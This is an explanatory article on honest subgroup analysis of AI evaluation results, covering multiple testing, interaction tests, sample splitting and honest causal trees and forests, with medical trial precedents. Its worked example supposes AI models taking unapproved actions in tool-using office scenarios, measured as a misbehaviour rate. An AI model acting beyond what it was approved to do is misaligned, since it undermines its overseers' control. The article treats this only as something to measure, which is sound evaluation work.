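# Honest subgroup analysis of AI model behaviour

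## Why do patterns found by searching evaluation results mislead?

Subgroup analysis is the study of whether an average result holds equally for different kinds of case. Doctors use it to check whether a drug works better in younger patients than in older ones. People who evaluate AI models use it to check whether a model fails more often on long prompts, or whether an added instruction changes its behaviour more in one setting than in another. Statisticians call such an analysis honest when the data that suggested a pattern are not used to estimate its size. This matters because data are noisy, so an analyst who looks through enough kinds of case will find large apparent differences even when no real ones exist.

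### What an evaluation records

To evaluate a language model, evaluators give it a list of prompts, and a person, a program or a second model scores each answer, often as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. The evaluators record the prompts, answers and scores in a table, along with whatever else they know about each prompt, such as its length, language or topic. A yes/no property of a prompt, such as "the prompt is long", is called a descriptor, and each descriptor divides the table into two subgroups.

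Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats an evaluation's prompts as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, and the average score as an estimate of what the model would score across that population. He writes the score on prompt *i* as *s_i = x_i + ε_i*, where *x_i* is the score the model would average on that prompt over endlessly many answers, and *ε_i* is the difference between that average and the score of the one answer it gave. Chance therefore affects the result through both the choice of prompts and the sampling of answers. The sampling of answers alone can have a large effect. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, two runs of a single model can differ by more than the published scores of two competing models.

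Most evaluators write their prompts or collect them from wherever they can, rather than drawing them at random as Miller assumes. Error bars computed on that assumption don't account for any bias in how the prompts were chosen.

### Two kinds of subgroup claim

A subgroup claim is a statement that a model's behaviour, or the effect of some change on it, differs between one set of cases and another. A descriptive claim, such as "The failure rate is higher on prompts that contain a date", compares two rates. A claim about effects, such as "This instruction lowers the failure rate more on prompts that contain a date", compares two conditional average effects, each of which is the average effect of a change among cases that share some property. Each effect is a difference between two rates, so the claim depends on four rates.

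A model can fail more often on one group of prompts than another even if an intervention helps both groups equally. Suppose a model fails 50% of long prompts and 30% of short ones, and an added instruction reduces these rates to 40% and 20%. Long prompts still fail more often, but the instruction lowers both rates by 10 percentage points. Describing the failure rates takes one run over the prompts, while measuring the instruction's effect takes runs with and without it. Because the evaluators control the instruction, they can attribute the change to it, but they can't attribute the higher failure rate of long prompts to length, since those prompts may also be harder or concern different topics.

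*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, similarly distinguishes between asking whether a model has some trait and asking whether an intervention changes its behaviour. Its examples show why people look for context effects. Researchers had reported human-like moral preferences in GPT models, but many of the preferences reversed when others changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Trivial changes of format, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, have moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, though that figure calls for caution because it is the largest of many comparisons. Some context effects are real and very large, but they are difficult to tell from noise.

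Whether an effect differs between subgroups can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025), in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, retell an invented case in which a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in patients with one genotype and from 4% to 10% in patients with another. The second group gains more in percentage points (6 rather than 3), but the drug multiplies the cure rate by 2.5 in both groups. Likewise, an instruction that halves a model's failure rate in every subgroup will reduce it by more percentage points where the model failed more often to begin with. A claim that an instruction "works better" on hard prompts therefore means little unless its author states the scale.

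### Error bars for a single comparison

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value over imagined repeats of the same evaluation. For yes/no scores, Miller gives it as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of prompts. If a model fails 40% of 200 prompts, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed rate, here from about 33% to 47%. Over many evaluations, about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.

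To compare two subgroups, an analyst divides the gap between their failure rates by the standard error of that gap. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the true gap were zero. Analysts conventionally call a gap "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors. When the true gap is zero, one test in twenty will therefore be significant by chance.

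That rate is tolerable for a single question that the analyst fixed before seeing the data. The trouble begins when the analyst has many.

### Forty descriptors that do not matter

Suppose a model fails 80 of 200 prompts. An evaluator has tagged every prompt with 40 descriptors, such as whether it contains a date, ends in a question mark, or mentions a country. Each descriptor is true of exactly half the prompts. The descriptors are independent of one another and none is related to failure, so for each one, the true difference in failure rate between prompts that have it and prompts that don't is zero.

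Each descriptor compares 100 prompts with 100 others. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = √0.0048 = 0.069,

or 6.9 points, and a gap therefore counts as significant once it passes 1.96 × 6.9 = 13.6 points. Any one descriptor has a 95% chance of staying below that line. All 40 stay below it with probability 0.95^40 = 0.13. The chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is the remaining 87%, and on average there will be two.

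The size of the largest gap follows from the same reasoning. It falls below some value *g* only if all 40 gaps do. For that to happen half the time, each gap must fall below *g* with probability 0.5^(1/40) = 0.983. A normally distributed error stays within 2.38 standard errors of zero with that probability, and 2.38 × 6.93 is about 16.5 points. This is the median largest gap: in half of all such searches, the best-looking descriptor shows a difference of more than 16.5 points. In one search out of twenty it shows more than 22. (These figures use the normal curve. Real failures come in whole numbers, which shifts the percentages by a few points and changes nothing of substance.)

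The evaluator reports that the model fails 48% of prompts containing a date and 32% of the rest, a gap of 16 points (p = 0.02, 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 30 points). The calculation would be correct if the evaluator had asked only about dates. On 200 fresh prompts, the gap for the same descriptor would be less than 5 points half the time, and would be as likely to be in the opposite direction as in the same one. In honest estimation, the evaluator therefore sets part of the data aside before the search begins.

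The number of descriptors drives the result:

| Independent descriptors searched | Expected number with p < 0.05 | Chance of at least one | Median largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% | 12.7 points |
| 40 | 2 | 87% | 16.5 points |
| 100 | 5 | 99% | 18.7 points |

Ratkovic (2020) points out in *Subgroup Analysis* that the number of possible subgroups grows exponentially with the number of recorded properties. Even 40 descriptors, taken two at a time ("long and contains a date", "long and contains no date"), define 3,120 subgroups. These are smaller than subgroups defined by a single descriptor, so their estimates are noisier. Many overlap heavily, so they don't behave like 3,120 independent tests, but an analyst who allows combinations still has far more than 40 chances to mistake noise for a pattern.

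The same problem can arise without anyone running 40 formal tests. An evaluator who reads through the failures, notices that several involve dates and then tests only dates has also searched the results. This informal search is worse in one way, because it leaves no count of the patterns the evaluator would have noticed if they had been present.

### When some of the patterns are real

The example assumed that nothing was there to find. In practice some descriptors do matter, and searching distorts those too.

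Suppose the true failure rate is 5 percentage points higher for prompts containing a date. With 100 prompts on each side, the standard error is 6.9 points, and the probability of a significant result, called the test's power, is about 11%. Only observed gaps above 13.6 points are significant, so any significant estimate is far from the true value. Significant estimates average about 17 points in size, more than three times the true gap. This is an example of the winner's curse, in which the largest of many noisy estimates tends to exceed its true value because both a real effect and a lucky error helped make it the largest. Detecting a 5-point gap 80% of the time would take roughly 3,000 prompts in total, while 200 are enough for a gap of about 20 points.

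Low power also raises the share of reported findings that are false. Suppose 4 of the 40 descriptors have true gaps of 20 points and the other 36 have none. The evaluator can expect about 3.3 real discoveries and 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 false ones, so about a third of the findings are false. If the 4 true gaps are only 5 points each, the expected real discoveries drop to about 0.4 while the false ones stay at 1.8, and roughly four findings in five are false. The expected share of false findings among those reported is called the false discovery rate. Testing at p < 0.05 does not keep this rate below 5%, although people often assume it does, and both cases here used that same threshold. Analysts can correct the p-values for the number of tests, but this leaves the inflated 17-point estimate unchanged.

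### Significant in one group and not in the other

Even without searching for patterns, evaluators can wrongly conclude that an effect differs between two subgroups because it is statistically significant in only one of them. Suppose an evaluator has 400 prompts, half of them long and half short, and adds an instruction to a random half of each group. On long prompts the failure rate falls from 50% to 35%, a drop of 15 points with a standard error of 6.9 (p = 0.03). On short prompts it falls from 40% to 32%, a drop of 8 points with a standard error of 6.8 (p = 0.24). These results do not show that the instruction works on long prompts but not on short ones.

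The data don't support that. The two p-values answer two separate questions, whether the effect on long prompts is zero and whether the effect on short prompts is zero, while the claim is about the difference between the effects. Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, give the test that addresses it, the interaction test. Take the two estimates *E₁* and *E₂*, which must come from separate cases, and compute

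*d* = *E₁* − *E₂*, SE(*d*) = √(SE(*E₁*)² + SE(*E₂*)²), *z* = *d*/SE(*d*).

A value of *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. Here *d* is 7 points and its standard error is √(6.9² + 6.8²) = 9.7 points, so *z* is 0.72 and the p-value is 0.47. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −12 to +26 points. The instruction may have a much larger effect on long prompts or a somewhat smaller one, and 400 prompts are too few to tell which.

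Altman and Bland's example comes from pooled trials of hormone replacement therapy. The therapy cut the risk of fracture by 33% in women under 60 (P = 0.03) and by 12% in older women (P = 0.22). The interaction test gave P = 0.2, so there was no good evidence that the effect depended on age. More striking contrasts can also mean little, even when most readers would call one result very strong and ignore the other. As *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out, p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 correspond to estimates 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero. If they come from two runs of an identical experiment, the difference of 1.53 has a standard error of √2, so *z* is only about 1.1.

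The formula requires the two groups to have no cases in common, so it doesn't apply when comparing a subgroup with the overall average, as evaluators might easily do. The overall average includes the prompts that contain a date, so those prompts should be compared with prompts that contain no date.

Interaction tests also need many prompts. In the example above, the standard error is 4.8 points for the instruction's overall effect and 9.7 points, twice as large, for the difference between its effects on the two halves. Detecting a difference between subgroups as big as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many prompts, and detecting one half as big takes sixteen times as many. Evaluators can reduce the number needed by running every prompt both with and without the instruction and analysing the change on each prompt. Miller recommends this kind of pairing for comparing two models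 on the same questions, because it cancels much of the variation between easy and hard questions. The same formula applies to the subgroup estimates and their smaller standard errors.

### The precedent in medicine

Medical statisticians encountered these problems decades ago. The best-known example comes from ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988 that randomly assigned about 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks to a month of aspirin or placebo. Aspirin clearly worked. Of the 8,587 patients on aspirin, 804 died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 on placebo. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) describes how analysts then divided the patients by astrological sign, searched all 12 signs for the least promising results, and combined them. For patients born under Libra or Gemini, aspirin appeared useless, with 150 deaths on aspirin and 147 on placebo. In the other ten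 signs there were 654 deaths on aspirin and 869 on placebo, and among Capricorns aspirin appeared to halve mortality.

An interaction test would not have prevented this mistake. The trial's published estimates put the odds of death with aspirin 9% higher in the two signs, with a standard error of 13 points, and 28% lower in the rest, with a standard error of 5. The difference is 37 points with a standard error of about 14, giving a *z* of roughly 2.7 and a p-value below 0.01. The test is valid for two groups chosen beforehand, but these two signs were picked because their results looked bad, and a formula that uses only the final two estimates cannot correct for that selection.

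ISIS-1, an earlier heart attack trial of the drug atenolol, shows how unstable the best-looking subgroup can be. EBCTCG, a collaboration of breast cancer trialists, tabulates the trial's results by star sign. Over the first two days of treatment, atenolol cut deaths by 71% among patients born under Leo, against 30% overall, and Leo was the only sign with a significant benefit on its own. Over the first week, the only such sign was Scorpio.

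A chance pattern involving star signs is easy to recognise because few people believe star signs could cause it. Chance patterns are harder to recognise when they involve ordinary descriptors, such as whether a prompt contains a date. Sleight (2000), in *Subgroup analyses in clinical trials*, warns that people can usually find plausible explanations for subgroup effects that chance produced. For example, anyone who has worked with language models could quickly explain why dates should confuse them, or explain the opposite result.

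Published trials suggest that researchers did not heed the warning. In one set of 64 randomised trials, the abstracts made 117 claims of a subgroup difference, but only 46 had support from a significant interaction test in the trials' own data. The investigators had planned 13 of those 46 in advance and had adjusted only one for the number of tests. By 2016 other researchers had tried to corroborate five of the 46 and had found no significant subgroup difference in any of them. Cancer trials look little better. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, which covers 379 trials, reports low or very low credibility for most such claims.

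Five retests are a small sample, and a retest can miss a real difference if it has too little statistical power. The effect sizes are more informative than the failed significance tests. In every meta-analysis that revisited one of the claims, the difference was closer to zero than first reported, as expected from the winner's curse.

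## How does honest estimation work?

The published subgroup claims shrank when retested because the new data had played no part in choosing the subgroups. An evaluator can get the same protection from a single evaluation through sample splitting, which means randomly dividing the cases into two parts before looking at any results. The evaluator can search the first part, the discovery sample, as freely as they like. They look at the second part, the confirmation sample, only after fixing the subgroups, and take every reported estimate from it.

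### The forty descriptors with half the prompts set aside

Take the same 200 prompts, of which the model fails 40%, and the same 40 descriptors, none related to failure. The evaluator now searches only 100 prompts. Each descriptor compares 50 prompts with 50 others, and the standard error of the gap is

√(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/50 + 1/50)) = √0.0096 = 0.098,

or 9.8 points. The median largest gap is 2.38 × 9.8, about 23 points. It was 16.5 points when the evaluator searched all 200 prompts, so the search now produces an even more impressive false pattern, because smaller samples are noisier.

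Suppose the best-looking descriptor is again "contains a date", with a gap of 23 points. The evaluator commits to that one claim and computes the same gap on the 100 prompts set aside. Dates ranked first because of chance errors in the first 100 prompts, and those errors do not affect the second 100. The confirmation estimate therefore centres on the true gap, zero, with a standard error of 9.8 points. It falls within 7 points of zero half the time and is significant 5% of the time, compared with an 87% chance of at least one significant result when the evaluator searched and tested on the same 200 prompts.

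Honest estimation does not pull estimates towards zero. If prompts with dates really failed 20 points more often, the confirmation estimate would centre on 20. But the estimate is less precise, so a gap must now exceed 19.2 points to be significant, up from 13.6.

### The honest causal tree

Checking descriptors one at a time misses patterns that depend on combinations, such as an instruction that fails only on long prompts with a deadline. In *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, Athey and Imbens (2015) proposed a method that searches for such combinations automatically and gives valid estimates. They call a model honest if the analyst uses different information to choose its structure and to estimate the quantities within it. Their structure is a tree, a series of yes/no questions that sorts each case into one of several final groups, called leaves.

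Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an instruction in the system prompt (text a developer places ahead of the user's messages) stops a model from taking unapproved actions. The evaluator has 2,000 scenarios, each an office task that the model carries out with software tools, and has recorded several features, or covariates, of each one, such as the number of tools available, the length of the text and whether there is a deadline. The outcome is 1 if the model takes an unapproved action and 0 otherwise. The analysis has four steps.

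1. The evaluator flips a coin for each scenario. Heads adds the instruction, which makes the scenario a treated case, and tails leaves it out, which makes the scenario a control.
2. The evaluator assigns 1,000 scenarios at random to the discovery sample and the other 1,000 to the confirmation sample.
3. On the discovery sample, a program tries every feature and every cut-off, and makes the split that best separates scenarios where the instruction has different effects. It then splits the resulting groups in the same way, and finally removes splits that do not hold up in checks within the discovery sample.
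4. The evaluator freezes the tree, sorts the confirmation scenarios into its leaves, and estimates the instruction's effect in each leaf from those scenarios alone.

The estimate for a leaf ℓ is the treated mean minus the control mean,

τ̂(ℓ) = Ȳ₁(ℓ) − Ȳ₀(ℓ),

where Ȳ₁(ℓ) is the misbehaviour rate among scenarios in the leaf that had the instruction and Ȳ₀(ℓ) is the rate among those that did not. Suppose the program splits first on whether a scenario offers more than five tools, and then splits the scenarios with many tools by whether they have a deadline. The results might look like this:

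| Leaf | Confirmation scenarios | Rate with instruction | Rate without | Effect in confirmation (95% interval) | Effect in discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few tools | 500 | 16% | 30% | −14 points (−21 to −7) | −16 points |
| Many tools, no deadline | 300 | 24% | 36% | −12 points (−22 to −2) | −15 points |
| Many tools, deadline | 200 | 41% | 43% | −2 points (−16 to +12) | +12 points |

In the discovery sample, the instruction seemed to backfire when the model had many tools and a deadline, but the confirmation sample gives no sign of that. It also doesn't show that a deadline cancels the instruction's benefit, since an interaction test between the second and third leaves gives a p-value of about 0.25.

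The features used to split the scenarios must be ones that the instruction cannot change, such as the number of tools available to the model. The length of the model's answer is unsuitable because the instruction may make answers shorter. Splitting on length would then compare different kinds of scenario with and without the instruction.

Athey and Imbens designed the method for settings where each case is either treated or not, so nobody observes the effect on a single case. Evaluators who run every scenario both with and without the instruction can instead fit an ordinary prediction tree to the changes in behaviour, still using separate scenarios to find the subgroups and to confirm them.

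### How the program chooses splits

The program needs a score for comparing one way of dividing the cases with another. A natural goal is to make the squared error of the estimated effects as small as possible. Athey and Imbens show that, when a separate sample will supply the final estimates, this is the same as maximising

(average of the squared true leaf effects) − (average variance of the leaf estimates).

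Neither part is known, so the program estimates both from the discovery sample. Let that sample contain *N* cases, of which a share *p* are treated. Let ℓᵢ be the leaf that contains case *i*, and let *S*₁²(ℓ) and *S*₀²(ℓ) be the variances of the outcome among the treated and control cases in leaf ℓ. The score is

(1/*N*) Σᵢ τ̂(ℓᵢ)² − (2/*N*) Σ_ℓ [ *S*₁²(ℓ)/*p* + *S*₀²(ℓ)/(1 − *p*) ].

The first term grows as the leaf effects move apart. If the instruction lowers misbehaviour by 8 points overall, the first term for a tree with a single leaf is 0.08² = 0.0064. A tree with two equally sized leaves, with effects of −16 and 0 points, has the same average effect, but its first term is (0.16² + 0²)/2 = 0.0128.

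The second term is the variance penalty. Every extra leaf adds to the sum, because dividing the same cases among more leaves makes each estimate noisier. The factor of 2 covers two problems. Squaring a noisy estimate gives too large a result on average, by exactly the variance of the estimate, so the first term overstates how much the true effects vary. Half of the penalty removes that excess. The other half allows for noise in the final estimates, which come from a confirmation sample the same size as the discovery sample. If the two samples differ in size, 2/*N* becomes 1/*N*_discovery + 1/*N*_confirmation.

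For example, with 1,000 discovery scenarios, half of them treated, and a misbehaviour rate near 30% throughout, *S*² is about 0.21. Splitting the scenarios into two equal leaves raises the penalty by 0.0017. If the effects in the two leaves differ by *g*, the split also raises the first term by *g*²/4, so it improves the score once *g* exceeds about 8.2 percentage points, which is only 1.4 standard errors of the difference.

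A split that has nothing to do with the instruction's effect will pass that threshold about 16% of the time. If the program can choose among dozens of features, at least one useless split will almost always pass. The penalty is therefore much weaker than a significance test, and Athey and Imbens add cross-validation as a second safeguard. The program repeatedly sets aside a fifth of the discovery sample, scores larger and smaller trees on it, and chooses the size that does best. Some useless splits still survive, but they do limited harm under honest estimation because the confirmation sample will tend to show similar effects in the two leaves.

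### Why the estimates are unbiased

Let *Y*(1) be the outcome a scenario would have with the instruction, and *Y*(0) the outcome it would have without it. The true effect in a leaf, τ(ℓ), is the average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) over all scenarios in the population that belong to the leaf. Once the discovery sample has fixed the tree, which the formula calls Π, the boundaries of the leaf no longer depend on chance in the confirmation sample. The confirmation scenarios that fall inside it are a random sample of such scenarios, and the coin flips divided them at random between treatment and control. It follows that

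E[τ̂(ℓ) | Π] = E[*Y*(1) | leaf ℓ] − E[*Y*(0) | leaf ℓ] = τ(ℓ),

as long as the leaf contains at least one treated and one control case. The two samples must be independent, so all answers to one prompt belong in the same half.

The argument doesn't depend on how the leaves were chosen. Even if the program used a poor score, or a person read the discovery transcripts and picked a subgroup on a hunch, the estimate would still be right on average for that subgroup. Ordinary confidence intervals also work, for the same reason they work for groups fixed in advance, provided each leaf contains enough cases.

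Athey and Imbens use a very small example to show what goes wrong when one sample does both jobs. Every case is of type L or type R, and the analyst separates the two types only if the observed difference between their averages, *D*, exceeds some threshold *c*. Over all possible samples, *D* is right on average. The analyst, however, reports a difference only in samples where *D* came out large, and

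E[*D* | *D* > *c*] > E[*D*].

Suppose the true difference is zero, the standard error is 9.8 points and the analyst separates the types whenever the estimated difference *D* exceeds a threshold *c* of 9.8 points. The differences the analyst reports will then average about 15 points. If *D*′ is the same difference estimated in an independent confirmation sample, its error does not depend on *D*, so E[*D*′ | *D* > *c*] = E[*D*′] = 0.

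At every split, a tree chooses a grouping that scores well in the discovery sample. Putting cases with extreme outcomes together raises the score, so these cases tend to end up in the same leaf. The leaf averages in the discovery sample are therefore more extreme than they would be in new data.

### How well the intervals performed

Athey and Imbens tested their method on simulated data, where they knew the true effects. They used three designs, with 2, 10 and 20 features. Half the cases were treated. In the first design, the effect rose steadily with one feature. In the other two, it depended on a few features, and only when their values were positive. Other features changed the outcome but not the effect, or had no influence. Each tree had 500 or 1,000 cases for discovery and the same number for confirmation. Athey and Imbens then counted how often 90% confidence intervals contained the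 true effect, for honest trees and for trees that used the same cases for discovery and confirmation.

| Design | Features | Cases in each half | Non-honest coverage | Honest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 500 | 85% | 90% |
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 85% | 90% |
| 2 | 10 | 500 | 81% | 90% |
| 2 | 10 | 1,000 | 83% | 89% |
| 3 | 20 | 500 | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 20 | 1,000 | 81% | 90% |

A 90% interval should miss the true value one time in ten. The non-honest intervals missed it up to twice as often as that, and doubling the data barely helped. The honest intervals always had coverage of 89% or 90%. The accuracy lost by using honest estimation depends on the application, according to *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025).

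In all three designs, the effects of the instruction-like treatment differed between cases, so many of the splits were genuine. That is why a drop from 90% to 80% may look mild next to the forty-descriptor example, where the search nearly always found something false. The simulations don't measure how badly non-honest trees do when there is nothing to find, which is the case that should worry an evaluator most.

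### From one tree to a forest

A single tree can change a lot if a few cases change. Forests reduce this instability by averaging many trees. Wager and Athey (2017) extended honest estimation to forests in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*. They call a tree honest if it uses each case's outcome either to place the splits or to estimate the effects in the leaves, "but not both".

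This definition concerns only outcomes, so the features of the estimation cases, and whether they were treated, may still influence the splits. An evaluator could read the confirmation prompts and check that each leaf will contain enough of them, as long as the scores stay hidden.

To grow each tree in what they call a causal forest, Wager and Athey draw a random subset of the cases and divide it in two. One half places the splits and the other supplies the leaf estimates. They repeat this for perhaps 2,000 trees. The forest's estimate for a scenario with features *x* is the average of the estimates from the leaves that *x* falls into,

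τ̂(*x*) = (1/*B*) Σ_b τ̂_b(*x*),

where *B* is the number of trees. Because every tree has its own random division, a case that places splits in one tree supplies estimates in another. All the data contribute to both jobs, although no single tree uses an outcome twice.

Wager and Athey also describe a way to grow honest trees without dividing the data. The program places splits by predicting which cases received the treatment, and ignores the outcomes until the tree is finished. This helps with observational data, where treated and untreated cases differ. It helps little when an evaluator assigned the instruction by coin flip, because the features of a case can't predict whether it received the instruction.

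A forest estimates the effect for each individual scenario, and its estimates vary more smoothly and are usually less noisy than those from one tree. Wager and Athey prove that, under certain conditions, these estimates approach a normal distribution around the true effect as the data grow, and they show how to compute confidence intervals. The forest does not give a short list of subgroups, because its two thousand trees have no common set of leaves. An evaluator who wants to claim that an instruction fails "when there are many tools and a deadline" still has to define that group and estimate its effect on data that were not used to find it.

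The intervals from a forest are also less reliable than those from a single honest tree, because the effect at one exact point *x* is harder to estimate than the average effect in a leaf. An honest leaf estimate is unbiased for that average. But if the effect peaks at *x*, every leaf around *x* includes cases with smaller effects, so the forest's estimate for *x* is too low. In one of Wager and Athey's simulations, with 10,000 cases and an effect that rose steeply in one corner of the data, the coverage of 95% intervals fell from 94% with two features to 73% with eight. According to their theory, more data would eventually fix this, but many evaluations have fewer than 10,000 cases.

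### Choosing splits by the interaction test

The variance penalty can favour a split even when the instruction's effect is the same on both sides. Suppose the model misbehaves in 10% of easy scenarios and 90% of hard ones, and the instruction has the same small effect on both. Separating easy from hard makes the outcomes within each leaf much more uniform. With 1,000 scenarios, half of them easy, the penalty falls from about 0.0020 to 0.0014, so the score improves. The split makes the effect estimates more precise, which is useful for prediction, but it will mislead an evaluator who assumes that every split marks a difference in the instruction's effect.

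Hadjipantelis, Chiang and Nagesh (2026), in *Significance-First Splitting*, a preprint from the travel company TripAdvisor, propose to grow the tree with a different score. For each candidate split, the program estimates the effect on the left, *U*_L, and on the right, *U*_R, and computes

*t*² = (*U*_R − *U*_L)² / [ *s*² (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂ + 1/*n*₃ + 1/*n*₄) ],

where *n*₁ to *n*₄ are the numbers of treated and control cases on each side and *s*² is the variance of the outcome within those four groups. This is the square of the interaction test's *z*, with one pooled variance in place of four separate ones. The program makes the split with the largest *t*². It then prunes the tree by cross-validation, using Athey and Imbens's score, and the held-out half supplies the leaf estimates as before. In the example of easy and hard scenarios, *t*² would be close to zero and the program would look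 elsewhere.

The program uses *t*² only to rank candidate splits. Because it picks the largest of many values, a large *t*² in the finished tree is not evidence of a real difference. Hadjipantelis and colleagues therefore advise users not to use a p-value to decide when to stop growing the tree.

In simulations adapted from those of 2015, the trees' 90% intervals covered the true leaf effect 90.3%, 89.4% and 90.0% of the time in three designs, averaged over 200 runs of each. Coverage had a standard deviation of 11 to 13 percentage points between runs, so in any one analysis the intervals may miss the true effect in noticeably more than a tenth of the leaves. On three marketing datasets, a forest of these trees ranked customers by their response to a promotion slightly better than a standard causal forest did. That comparison tests prediction and gives little evidence about whether the leaves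 of a single tree describe the right subgroups.

Athey and Imbens had already tried the single-tree version of the combination that Hadjipantelis and colleagues present as new. They grew honest trees that split on a squared *t*-statistic and pruned them with their own score. Coverage was 89% or 90%, as good as for their preferred method. The squared errors were about the same in the first two designs and 24% to 38% larger in the third. Hadjipantelis and colleagues' 2026 paper mainly adds a forest version and working software. Splitting on the interaction is still a reasonable choice for an evaluator who cares more about where an effect differs than about predicting it for each case, and the honest leaf estimates are unbiased with either score.

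### What honesty leaves open

An unbiased estimate for the chosen subgroup does not guarantee that the search chose the right one. In the earlier example with 100 discovery prompts, if one of the 40 descriptors has a true gap of 20 points and the other 39 have none, that descriptor shows the largest gap in only about 37% of searches. In the rest, the evaluator tests a descriptor with no true gap on the confirmation sample, correctly finds little there, and never learns about the real one.

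Honest estimation can still give very noisy estimates when a tree splits on numeric features, such as prompt length. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, studied the simplest case, in which treatment is random and has the same effect on everyone. With no real pattern to find, the best-looking cut-off often falls near the end of a feature's range, because a handful of cases can easily have an extreme average. This creates a very small leaf with a very noisy estimate. They prove that the largest error anywhere in the tree can shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size, and that honest estimation does not remove the problem. The estimates remain unbiased, but their variance is large, and intervals based on the normal curve may fail when a leaf contains only a few cases.

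A tree with a small average error across all cases may still be unreliable for the unusual subgroup that an evaluator wants to write about. The usual remedy is a minimum leaf size. Athey and Imbens required at least 25 treated and 25 control cases per leaf in the discovery sample. Even at that size, with a misbehaviour rate near 30%, the 95% interval for an effect extends about 25 percentage points in each direction. Higher minimums give narrower intervals, but they can force a small, real subgroup into the same leaf as its neighbours.

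The confirmation sample needs no correction for the number of splits the program tried, but multiple testing is still a concern when there are several leaves. Athey and Imbens's statement that researchers can report the intervals for their leaves "without concern about multiple testing" is therefore true only of the search. Honest trees in the larger simulations had about 12 leaves in two of the three designs. If each of 12 leaves has a 95% interval, the chance that at least one interval misses its true effect is 46%. The estimates are also unbiased only if the evaluator reports them whatever they turn out to be. Reporting only the most striking leaf brings back the winner's curse within the confirmation sample. When 12 equally noisy leaves have the same true effect, the largest estimate exceeds it by about 1.6 standard errors on average.

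Honest estimation also cannot show that an observed difference is causal. Suppose the evaluator used logs from real deployments instead of flipping coins, and developers had added the instruction mainly to the riskier applications. Misbehaviour might then be more common with the instruction. Both halves of the data would show the same misleading difference, so the confirmation sample would not reveal the error. To use the method on such data, Athey and Imbens have to assume that the recorded features account for every relevant difference between treated and untreated cases, and splitting the data does not test that assumption.

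Even when the evaluator randomised the instruction, the same caution applies to the scenarios' features, because those were not randomised. If the instruction works less well in scenarios with many tools, the reason could be the number of tools or something that tends to go with it, such as scenario length. To find out which, the evaluator would have to vary the number of tools at random.

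## What does splitting the data cost, and how much does the result depend on the split?

Honest estimation leaves less data for both the search and the final estimates. The result also depends on how the prompts were randomly split, and a different split might have led the evaluator to a different subgroup. Some researchers think honest estimation is a bad default because of the lost data. Others have looked for ways to make the result depend less on a single split.

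### What a smaller search misses

Return to the 200 prompts and 40 descriptors with a single real pattern, a gap of 20 percentage points for prompts that contain a date. One evaluator searches all 200 prompts and reports the largest gap from those same prompts. Another searches 100 and takes the estimate from the other 100. Over many repetitions, the normal curve gives these results:

| | All 200 prompts for both jobs | 100 to search, 100 to confirm |
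|---|---|---|
| The search picks dates | 67% | 37% |
| Average estimate when it does | 23 points | 20 points |
| Average estimate for dates, counting other picks as zero | 16 points | 7 points |
| Significant result for dates | 66% | 19% |
| Significant result for a descriptor that doesn't matter | 31% | 3% |

The evaluator who splits the data rarely reports anything false, but misses the real pattern four times in five. The evaluator who uses all the data usually finds the pattern and slightly exaggerates it, but in nearly a third of searches reports a gap of about 18 points for a descriptor unrelated to failure.

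In *Honesty in Causal Forests*, Yanfang Hou and Carlos Fernández-Loría use a similar example to argue against making honesty the default. They consider a tree with a single split. Only one of many yes/no features matters. The treatment has an effect of +θ on cases that have this feature and −θ on cases that lack it. If the tree splits on any other feature, both leaves mix the two kinds of case, and the true average effect in each is zero.

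For a case that has the feature, the right answer is θ. Let *P*_H be the probability that an honest tree splits on the right feature. Its average estimate is *P*_H × θ, so its bias is

−θ(1 − *P*_H).

Hou and Fernández-Loría call this approximation bias, because it comes from sorting cases into groups that don't match the real differences. An adaptive tree, which uses all the data both to choose splits and to estimate effects, splits on the right feature more often. When it does, its estimate is too large on average, which is estimation bias. When it splits on a useless feature, it overestimates some effects and underestimates others, and these errors average to zero. Hou and Fernández-Loría prove that the adaptive tree's average estimate is still below θ, but closer to it than the honest tree's. In the third row of the table, for example, the true gap is 20 points, and the average estimate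 is 16 for the adaptive tree and 7 for the honest tree.

### The benchmark results

Hou and Fernández-Loría then compared honest and adaptive forests on data from a 2016 competition for causal methods. Each dataset pairs 4,802 real records of 58 features with simulated outcomes, so the researchers know the true effect for every case. They reassigned the treatment at random, trained both kinds of forest on 4,000 cases, and measured how accurately each predicted the effects for the other 802. They used 7,500 datasets and set aside 496 in which neither forest detected any variation in the effect.

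The adaptive forest was more accurate in 75% of the remaining 7,004 datasets, but the margins were mostly small. Compared with picking the better forest each time, always using honesty captured 3.4 percentage points less of the variation in true effects on average, and never using it captured 1.4 points less. However, adaptive forests had larger losses than honest forests in the worst 2% of datasets.

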